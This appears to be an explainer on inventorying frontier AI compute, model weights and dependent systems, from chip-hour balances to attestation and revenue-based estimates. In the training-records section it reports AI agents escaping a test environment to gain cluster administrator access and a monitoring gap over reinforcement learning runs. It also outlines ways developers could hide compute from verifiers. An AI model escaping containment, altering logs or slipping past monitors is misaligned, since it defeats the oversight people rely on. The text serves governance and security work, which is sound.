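# Keeping accurate inventories of frontier AI compute, model weights and dependent systems

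## What an inventory records and who relies on it

An inventory of frontier AI is a full record of what exists, where it is, its condition and who is responsible for it. It covers the chips that train and run the most capable models, the files that contain those models, and the products and workflows that rely on them. A register is an inventory that a named body keeps in a fixed format, often under a legal duty.

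Suppose a developer's security team finds signs that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The team needs to know where every copy was and which chips could run the stolen one. It also needs to know which products use the same model, because a thief can study the weights at leisure and then attack those products. The team can't work this out by inspecting the model or walking through one data centre, so someone has to have recorded it beforehand.

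The same records help distinguish the theft of a model's weights from a lesser breach. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that users had gained access to the model, apparently by guessing its location. Anthropic can cut off intruders' access to a model running on machines it controls, but it cannot cut off a thief who has a copy of the weights on their own machine.

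### Chips and how to add them up

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives examples including Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. Manufacturers build the packaged chip into a device called an accelerator and put accelerators into servers, which slot into data centre racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one job. A data centre is the site that houses the chips, with their power and cooling, and it may hold clusters belonging to several companies.

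The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP; a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. Since chips differ widely in speed, a bare count of them says little about capacity, and analysts convert to H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

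One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32, based on the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, which converts 215,200 A100s into 67,855 H100-equivalents. A fleet of 10,000 TPUv7s and 10,000 A100s is therefore about 26,200 H100-equivalents, of which the TPUs contribute about 23,000.

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, but the speed at which chips run a finished model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the group's hardware data, includes a November 2026 estimate based on an index that counts those too. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. It is safer to record the chip model and the number of chips, and to calculate H100-equivalents when needed, because a stored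 total alone cannot be recalculated when the measure changes.

### Weights and their copies

A 2024 report by RAND, the US research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A large model has billions of them, and anyone who holds them can run it. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. Engineers then make further versions of the finished model. A fine-tuned copy has had extra training for a narrower purpose. A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality.

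A stolen model can run on fewer chips if it is compressed. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for an H100 and 180 for a B200, so a thief would need at least 13 H100s or six B200s to hold the file. If the model is compressed to half a byte per weight, seven H100s are enough to hold it, and a common type of server has eight. An inventory that lists only the full-size original would lead investigators to look for a bigger machine than the thief needs.

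Copies of model weights also exist outside storage systems. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, RAND distinguishes at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public API (the interface by which outside programs send requests to a model), and installation on a customer's own premises. In an October 2023 statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. OpenAI has since added Oracle and CoreWeave to its main suppliers of compute. An operator must load a model's weights onto chips to run it, so each new supplier can add places where copies are held.

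### Dependent systems

A dependent system is any product, agent, derived model or workflow that stops working or changes if a given model does. One product may depend on several models. In July 2026, Andy Fang, co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, wrote that its AI code reviewer sends easier work to Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5 (HaystackID, *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*). An inventory entry that named Anthropic as the code reviewer's supplier would be true but would omit the use of Kimi K2.6, which drew the attention of Congress.

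Compute, model weights and dependent systems need different kinds of record. A chip is a physical object that is in one place at a time, can carry a serial number, and leaves an empty slot if someone removes it. People with access to the building can therefore keep track of chips by counting them.

Counting the copies of a model's weights does not reveal theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. It helps to record each act of copying and each device that has held a copy. Part of this can be automated. *Who Governs the Machine? (2026)*, which proposes a scheme for governing AI systems inside companies, recommends checking models with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes it, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy will not match the model it was made from, and someone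 has to record the link between them.

A dependency is a relationship between a model and something else. A programmer can create one by changing a line of configuration, and nobody is obliged to record it. With an open-weight model such as Kimi, whose weights anyone may download, there may not even be a contract or an invoice for the finance department to find.

### What developers, governments and auditors want from it

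Developers want an inventory they can act on, both in daily work and in an emergency. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads over Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Scheduling work this way requires knowing what is available and where. For weights, the motive is security. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (2025)*, which applies to the few providers of the most advanced models, requires a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where a model's parameters are stored, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The registry itself needs protection because a complete list of where the copies are would also be useful to a thief.

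Companies that build on someone else's model also need to know which of their systems depend on it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. To comply without switching everything off, a customer would have to know which of its systems called those two models and who used each system. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends an AI bill of materials for every deployed model, listing its architecture, data sources, fine-tuning history, components and versions. This is the AI equivalent of the software bill of materials (SBOM) that programmers already use.

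Governments ask about chips, model weights and dependent systems. On chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes a register in which owners report what chips they have and where, and update it at every sale. It rates this as feasible within a year. On weights, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage, whether they could prevent the theft of their models, and whether they have a policy of telling the US government about threats. On dependent systems, two House committee chairmen asked DoorDash about models in development, testing, staging or production, so a list of only its live products would not have been enough.

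An auditor needs an independent record to compare the inventory with. Comparing the two and explaining every difference is called reconciliation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* proposes a worldwide register of chip production in which inspectors would check entries against factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large buyers. Reconciliation fails if both records come from the same source, so an auditor will also ask where each entry came from, who made it and when.

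### Owner, renter and user

The number of chips attributed to OpenAI depends heavily on whether an inventory counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses, because it owns very little of the hardware it works with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic used about 1.19 million and also rented most of them. A table with a single column headed "company" can record either the owner or the user of the chips, but not both. In practice, different people fill it in differently, so the rows can't be added into a meaningful total.

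An inventory needs separate fields for the chips' owner, renter and user. The owner has title to the chips and can sell, move or scrap them. The renter has a contractual right to the capacity. The user is the party whose work is running on the chips, and so whose weights are in the chips' memory.

It has become hard for outsiders to tell who owns AI chips. Forkast describes a financing arrangement in which a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction, buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The legal owner is then a financial shell with no AI business, and a government official who contacted it about security would learn nothing. Epoch AI informally attributes chips to the company that controls them, and warns readers not to use its figures to work out a company's assets. That suits its purpose, but an agency that needs the legally responsible party would have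 to record the legal owner separately. Under some of Anthropic's newer leases, partners will obtain the sites and power and manage the data centres. An operator field is worth adding in those cases, because the operator's staff are the people with physical access to the machines.

A renter's share can change quickly. SpaceX wrote in its IPO filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II site while providing its competitor Anthropic with capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. By October, after further deals, the figure was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

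The use of a chip changes even faster. Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads, so the same chips may train a model one day and serve customers the next. Only the scheduling logs record what a given chip was doing at a given hour.

The location and owner of a data centre do not establish who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which maps the world's clusters, notes that many of them are available remotely through cloud services. A lab also does not necessarily have use of all its parent company's hardware. Google divides its chips among its AI lab Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) treats a large portion of them as unavailable to the lab.

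For the stolen model, the user field matters most at first because it shows where the weights have been. An export-control officer looking for a missing server would start with the owner and address fields.

### How a record can be wrong

Inventories have six common kinds of error, and a check that finds one kind may miss another. The example of a ghost record below uses a figure from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not yet begun.

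| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Something exists but the inventory does not list it | Smuggled Nvidia chips in China, which Epoch AI's ownership chart omits unless the reader switches them on |
| Ghost record | The inventory lists something that is no longer there, or never was | Someone enters capacity from Anthropic's $321.4 billion of future leases as if it were already running |
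| Duplicate record | The same thing appears twice | Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, and an analyst adds up both companies' capacity |
| Wrong detail | The thing exists but the entry misdescribes it | "100,000 GB200": each GB200 unit contains two GPUs, so the entry could mean 100,000 GPUs or 200,000 |
| Stale record | The entry was right when made and has since become wrong | OpenAI's estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 were under a quarter of its fleet a year later |
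| Wrong scope | The entry is right but covers something other than what the reader needs | A reader takes Google's total for Google DeepMind's |

Errors in an inventory can cancel out. If it omits 1,000 chips and still lists 1,000 others that were scrapped, the total is correct even though the records for 2,000 chips are wrong. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that the entries are right. It is almost no help with the question of the stolen model, where one unlisted copy is enough to cause the harm.

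Some inventory errors are deliberate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance? (2026)* considers developers who want to stay below a regulator's threshold while training across many sites. They could add older, unregistered chips to their new, registered ones and so push a training run over the limit without the regulator's knowledge. These missing records will cluster where someone has a reason to hide things, so an auditor should not assume that the unlisted chips resemble the listed ones.

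Many discrepancies between honestly kept records come from timing. Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished server must then reach its buyer, and installation can take weeks or months more. During that time, the vendor can correctly record the chip as sold while the buyer correctly records no working machine. A field for the chip's state (ordered, delivered, installed, running, retired) resolves most such cases. Retirement needs particular care because the owner of a dead chip gains nothing by reporting it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a proposed register that would require reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning.

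### Choices to make before counting

Whoever sets up an inventory should first write down its purpose, because the purpose determines which facts belong in it and what counts as an error. For example, a table that credits Google with every chip it owns records ownership correctly but greatly overstates what DeepMind can train on. Epoch AI states that its ownership data is meant to show researchers, policymakers and the public which companies control the world's AI compute, and that it is not a tool for financial analysis.

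An inventory should also state what it includes and excludes. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude unsold stock and, as of early 2026, did not cover which countries the chips were in. Stating such exclusions keeps readers from mistaking an omission for a zero. For a developer, the hard cases are more likely to be old checkpoints, compressed copies on researchers' machines, and models in testing that no customer has seen. All of these belong in the inventory if its purpose is to respond to theft. The documentation for Epoch AI's public dataset of AI clusters is a reasonable example to follow. It covers which clusters qualify, what each field means, and how staff add and audit entries, and it includes a log of changes.

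How detailed a record should be depends on the decision it supports. An economist following national capacity can work with quarterly totals for each type of chip, but an investigator tracing a diverted server needs serial numbers, and a security team needs a list of every device that holds weights. Extra detail can make a record worse, because each added field can go out of date, and a precise entry that nobody maintains is more misleading than a rough one with a range that reflects the uncertainty. Epoch AI, for example, gives a range of 165,507 to 279,450 for its estimate of 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022.

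The same row lists a researcher, Joshua You, and the date and time of the entry. Every entry in an inventory should likewise name someone who can say where the figure came from and whose job is to correct it. The EU Code suggests clearly allocating responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, at senior management level where appropriate, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. A senior manager can answer for the inventory as a whole but will not know that a researcher copied a checkpoint to a test server. The person named on an entry should work closely enough with the item to know when it moves. When that person leaves the company or changes jobs, someone else has to be named on the entry and take responsibility for it.

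## Recording chips and training runs inside a developer

A developer can keep a better record of its own chips than any outsider can, because it orders the chips, receives them and runs the software that assigns jobs to them. These activities already leave records in the purchasing system, at the loading dock, on the network or in the job logs. Most of the effort goes into matching these records, since each department tends to have its own name for the same machine.

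### From order to scrap

| Step | What to record | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Chip model, quantity, supplier, legal owner, expected date and site | Purchase order |
| Delivery | Serial numbers, date, site, person who signed | Supplier's packing list and a scan at the dock |
| Installation | Building, rack, slot, server, results of the first tests | Technician's work order |
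| Discovery | Serial number, network address, firmware version, time of last response | Software that queries every server |
| Assignment | Job, user, project, start and end times | Scheduler's log |
| Repair | Old and new serial numbers, dates, destination of the faulty part | Repair ticket |
| Resale or scrapping | Buyer or recycler, date, proof of wiped drives | Sales contract or destruction certificate |

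Entries for individual chips start at delivery, because before then the inventory can record only a quantity. Staff should scan the serial numbers at the dock before comparing them with the supplier's packing list, because people who work from a list tend to tick off what they expect to find. The scan has to include each chip's serial number, since a technician may later move a chip to another server, and a record of the server's serial number alone won't show where it went. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose a chain of custody for the whole supply chain, in which each firm documents every transfer and every period of storage. A developer that files those documents with the chip's entry can show where the chip came from.

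Once chips are installed, software can help check the inventory. Most data-centre servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that responds to queries even when the server is off. A discovery tool queries every controller on the network to list the hardware, and driver software on a running server can read the identifiers of individual chips. If these checks find a chip with no entry in the inventory, a record is missing. An entry with no detected chip may be a ghost record, but the chip may also be in a spares cage or on an isolated network that the tool can't reach.

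The tool should never correct the asset list by itself. If it deleted every chip it could no longer find, it would remove a stolen server's chips from the inventory soon after the theft. A person should have to resolve each difference and give a reason.

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, produces by far the most entries. It usually identifies a machine by its host name, which stays the same when a technician replaces the chips inside. If a security team wants to know which chips held a stolen model's weights in March, it can get the host names from the scheduler's log, but it also needs a dated history of which chips were in each host to find their serial numbers.

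Repairs regularly cause errors that cancel out in the totals. If a technician replaces a faulty chip and nobody records the swap, the inventory still lists the old chip and omits the new one. A fleet of 20,000 chips that needed 1% of them replaced each month would have 2,400 swaps a year. The developer also needs to record where each faulty chip goes, because the vendor may refurbish it and sell it to someone else. A chip's main memory loses its contents without power, but a server's drives keep theirs and may hold copies of a model's weights, so someone has to wipe or remove the drives before a whole server goes out for repair.

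When the developer sells or scraps a chip, it should keep the chip's entry in the inventory and record the final state and the name of any buyer. Investigators who find a server where it should not be will start from its serial number, and a seller that has deleted the entry can't tell them who bought it.

### Rented chips

A customer renting chips can see the type and number of machines, the region and the hours on its bill. If it rents whole servers, it can often read the chips' identifiers and performance counters too. It generally can't see which building the servers are in, who used them before, or whether the provider is renting them from another company. With a managed service, where the provider chooses the machines and runs the customer's training job on them, the customer may not even know the number of chips.

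The provider already has much of this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies collect for billing, fraud detection and tuning their services: hardware configuration, chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. A customer that requests these records in its contract is therefore mostly asking for copies of existing records. The most useful record is a monthly statement of chip-hours for each chip model and site, with hours lost to faults shown separately. The contract should also require the provider to name the owner and operator of each site, to report replaced chips and moves between sites, and to confirm that it has wiped the drives when the customer leaves.

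It should also specify how long the provider keeps its logs, because a customer may need them long after leaving, for instance to trace where a stolen model had been.

A cloud bill is a poor record of use because it shows only how much capacity the customer had. A customer that reserves 1,000 chips for a 720-hour month pays for 720,000 chip-hours, even if its jobs used only 600,000. The customer's own scheduler shows how that capacity was used. No single provider has a complete record, because, as Ansari points out, each provider's records cover only its own machines and leave out chips on the customer's premises. If a developer spreads a training run over three clouds, only the developer's own records can show the full run.

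### What attestation can prove

A serial number read over the network is only as trustworthy as the software that reads it, because someone who controls the firmware could make the chip report any number. Hardware attestation is a stronger check. The manufacturer builds a private key (a secret number) into each chip and certifies the matching public key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, usually together with a fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.

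A valid answer to an attestation challenge shows that something holding the chip's key responded just now. It doesn't show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing. The chip has to be switched on and connected, so attestation can't account for spares or broken parts. A verifier can challenge only the chips it knows about, so attestation can turn up ghost records but won't find a chip that the developer has left off the list and off the network.

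All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security issue for remote location checks, and it would be just as damaging to an inventory. An owner who extracted a chip's key could sell the chip and have a program on an ordinary server answer in its place, while the inventory still listed the chip as present. Scher and Thiergart also caution that Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing, the security feature on its chips that includes attestation, to withstand advanced physical attacks.

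In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing. But they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. How much these problems matter depends on who is hiding the chips. Within a company, it is likely to be an employee or contractor who has moved some hardware, and attestation makes that much harder to hide. A government concealing its own chips has the money and physical access to attack the attestation keys, so a verifier would also need on-site audits.

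### The record of training runs

One training run may consist of dozens of jobs, because engineers restart from the last checkpoint after a crash or add chips halfway through. The scheduler records these jobs separately, so the developer should give each run its own identifier before it starts and attach that identifier to every job. The run's entry can then list the person responsible, the purpose, the starting model, the code version, the data, the chips and hours used, and the checkpoints produced. Those checkpoints also need entries in the inventory of weights.

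Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to record. The model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Many of the chips spend their time generating these attempts, which is much the same work as answering customers. A developer that logs every job as either "training" or "inference" (running a model to get its output) can therefore record a large part of a reinforcement learning run as inference.

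Safety teams also have to work from the list of runs, and a company can have both a list and a safety process without connecting them. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its AI agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs when researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research began reviewing it in July 2026. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (Diario TI, *OpenAI*). A daily search for run identifiers that have no match in the monitoring system would catch such a gap early. Shared identifiers also help with later investigations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of a reinforcement learning run. Investigators can trace such a flag to a particular checkpoint only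 if it carries the run's identifier and the step number.

The entry should also include the run's total compute:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The calculation has to use the peak for the run's number format, because the H100's 8-bit peak is twice as high and using the wrong one doubles or halves the result.

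The number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run are easy to look up, but utilisation can be measured in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, which engineers calculate from the amount of text processed. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips performed. The second figure is often higher, because chips may recompute intermediate results to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures can be correct, so whoever records the run has to state which count they used.

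The H100 has built-in counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power, which a developer can use to check its calculation. They would not stop a determined cheat because, as Ansari notes, they are debugging tools that anyone can reach through firmware interfaces. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them, so a developer's run record may be the only evidence for the total it reports to a regulator.

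### A monthly balance of chip-hours

A list of runs can't reveal a run that nobody listed. To find one, the developer has to start from what its chips could have done and subtract what it can account for. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. Take an imaginary developer with 20,000 H100s, in a month of 720 hours:

| Item | Chip-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (20,000 × 720) | 14.4 million | Asset list |
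| Recorded runs | 12.9 million | Scheduler's log and run list |
| Failures | 0.7 million | Repair tickets and error logs |
| Idle | 0.5 million | Readings from the chips |
| Unexplained | 0.3 million | Remainder |

The idle figure has to be measured. If someone calculates it by subtracting the other items from the total, the unexplained remainder will be zero every month, whatever the chips were doing.

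The remainder here is 2.1% of capacity, equal to 417 chips running all month or the whole fleet running for 15 hours. It may have an ordinary cause. For example, recording 1,000 chips as running 12.5 days before technicians had finished connecting them would account for all 0.3 million hours. Engineers who log in to servers directly, without going through the scheduler, also use hours that don't appear in any job record. Breaking the remainder down by chip and by day usually narrows the possibilities. If the unexplained hours form a continuous block on the same few hundred machines, that suggests a wrong date or an unlisted job. If they are scattered thinly across the fleet, they more likely come from jobs whose end times were not logged.

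Power readings help distinguish idle chips from busy ones if the developer has meters on individual racks. Some events show up even on a site's main meter. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. But 417 chips are about 2% of this fleet, and ordinary variation in the power used by other jobs could easily hide their power use.

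The unexplained part comes to about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP (0.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a short piece of text). By that rule, this is enough to train a model with 60 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens. It is also more than the roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP OpenAI needed in 2020 for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

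The unaccounted-for compute is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. The runs recorded in the same month used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the same utilisation. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the developer lost track of the same amount each month, the unaccounted-for compute would take nearly two years to reach that threshold.

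Changing an existing model takes much less compute. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the same rule, so the unexplained hours would cover some 70 such jobs. One of them might be enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. An inspector enforcing a limit on very large training runs could reasonably accept a 2.1% gap, as long as it didn't recur and add up, but a security team could not, because a thief or a rogue employee would need only a small part of the unexplained hours.

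Proposals for international verification use the same arithmetic to prove that a developer has not carried out a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of this, called compute accounting. The developer provides verified records of all its workloads and shows that none of them contributed to such a run and that their FLOP add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

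The weak point is that recorded runs can hide other work. If the imaginary developer's runs could have finished in a tenth less time, they contain 1.29 million spare chip-hours, more than four times the unexplained remainder. A dishonest operator could report that a legitimate job ran less efficiently than it did and use the spare time for other work. To rule this out, a verifier has to know how efficiently a workload should run on a particular cluster, and Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the open research problems. Their scheme covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not cover 417 chips used for one month.

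### Chip-use registry or full transcript

Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds of record that a data-centre operator could keep of what its chips do, one of which would prove much more to an outsider than the other.

| | Low-detail registry | Training transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | For each workload: training or inference, model, project, size | Checkpoints, data, settings, random seed and anything else needed to repeat the run |
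| What it proves | Little on its own | With partial re-running, that the declared run leads to the declared weights |
| Main weakness | An operator can split one large run into several small entries | It contains the developer's most valuable secrets |
| Cost | A few fields per job, mostly already in the scheduler | Storage, strict security and a trusted place to re-run parts of it |

A well-run developer already has something close to the low-detail registry, which is often enough for internal purposes. The developer can check the registry's labels against power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers using these signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Such classifiers would catch careless labelling inside a company, but nobody has systematically tested them on deliberately disguised workloads, so they don't make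 the registry reliable evidence when a developer may be cheating.

A verifier can test a transcript by picking a stretch of the run between two checkpoints, loading the first, repeating the training steps with the same data and settings, and comparing the result with the second. It need not repeat the whole run. If an operator had faked 5% of the stretches and the verifier re-ran 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With 5,000 stretches in the run, this would use 1% of the original compute. The calculation optimistically assumes that a re-run always exposes a fake. Baker and colleagues still want tests for code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

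Transcripts also make it harder to hide a split run. A developer might train a model in secret for a while and then declare only the last part, starting from weights that are already mostly trained. Scher and Thiergart propose requiring each declared run to start from random weights generated from a stated seed, so that the verifier can regenerate those weights and compare them. Even a perfect transcript covers only the run it describes, so the verifier needs the chip-hour balance to check whether the chips also did something else.

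The main drawbacks of keeping a transcript are the storage it needs and the difficulty of keeping it secret. To resume training from a checkpoint, engineers need the model's weights and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. With a common method this comes to about 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Keeping 500 such checkpoints takes 6 petabytes, and a thief who stole any late checkpoint would have most of the finished model. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the transcript to stay encrypted except in a data centre that both sides trust. They think an operator could start keeping transcripts within a year, but that re-running parts of the training is one to five years away.

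For most developers it makes sense to keep low-detail entries for every job and full transcripts for the few largest runs. A developer that expects outside verification one day has to start saving transcripts before then, because it can't reconstruct the random seeds and data order afterwards.

Neither record is reliable if someone can edit it later. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and eventually gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to Diario TI. An intruder with that access can often alter the cluster's logs, including the ones that would show what it did. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Scheduler logs and run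 entries also need write-once storage, in an account that the cluster's administrators do not control.

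## Estimating compute without access to the data centre

Governments, researchers and rival companies don't have a developer's purchase orders or scheduler logs, so they have to work from what companies publish or can't easily hide, such as accounts, customs declarations and buildings that draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI runs public databases, called hubs, on chip sales, owners, users, imports and data centres. They contain estimated totals but no serial numbers.

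### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power. It reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold, so analysts divide one by the other:

number of chips = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales hub starts from Nvidia's compute revenue, which leaves out networking equipment, and deducts 1–5% for software and cloud services. Epoch AI then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

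In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year (February 2024 to January 2025), for example, compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or $99.2 billion after a 3% deduction. About $11 billion came from the new Blackwell generation, which the table below treats as B200s. Around 13% came from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. The rest came from the Hopper generation's H100 and H200. The prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

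| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.57 million |

The total depends most on the price used for the H100 and H200. Epoch AI's range for that year is $25,000 to $32,000, which gives 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the lower price and 3.25 million at the higher. The price range for the B200 changes the total by less than 100,000 either way, and the software deduction changes it by about 70,000. The total also depends on how revenue is split between Hopper and Blackwell chips, because a dollar spent on B200s bought nearly twice as much computing power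 as a dollar spent on H100s. Moving $5 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would add about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its total number of chips is only 2% too low because the two errors nearly cancel. But each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% too low.

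The method is weaker for companies that design their own chips, because they don't publish a price. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, then divides Google's estimated total payments to Broadcom by that price. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. If Broadcom's margin is 50%, Google pays $10,000, and if it is 65%, Google pays about $14,300. The same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026.

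Amazon's Trainium chips were the source of the hub's largest known error. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had drawn on its counts for two large campuses, scaling them up by guessing what share of all Trainium2 chips the campuses held. Its published version of this calculation puts that share between about 42% and 77%. Amazon's figure implies about 74%, if the campus counts are right.

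Most of the hub's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The hub leaves out smaller chipmakers, doesn't subtract retired chips, and aims to count all the chips that suppliers have delivered, including those not yet switched on. Company accounts also arrive late. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, by late October 2026, but that Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to July and contained no Rubin sales.

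### Assigning chips to owners and users

To work out who bought the chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners hub then divides that half using analysts' estimates, which for 2024 gave Microsoft about 21% of the revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. The shares must add up to what Nvidia disclosed, and each must be plausible given the company's capital spending. Keeping Meta at 11% in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of its spending while it was rapidly building AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised its share to about 13%. Epoch AI also adjusts for discounts, since large buyers pay 5–10% less than others and so get 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

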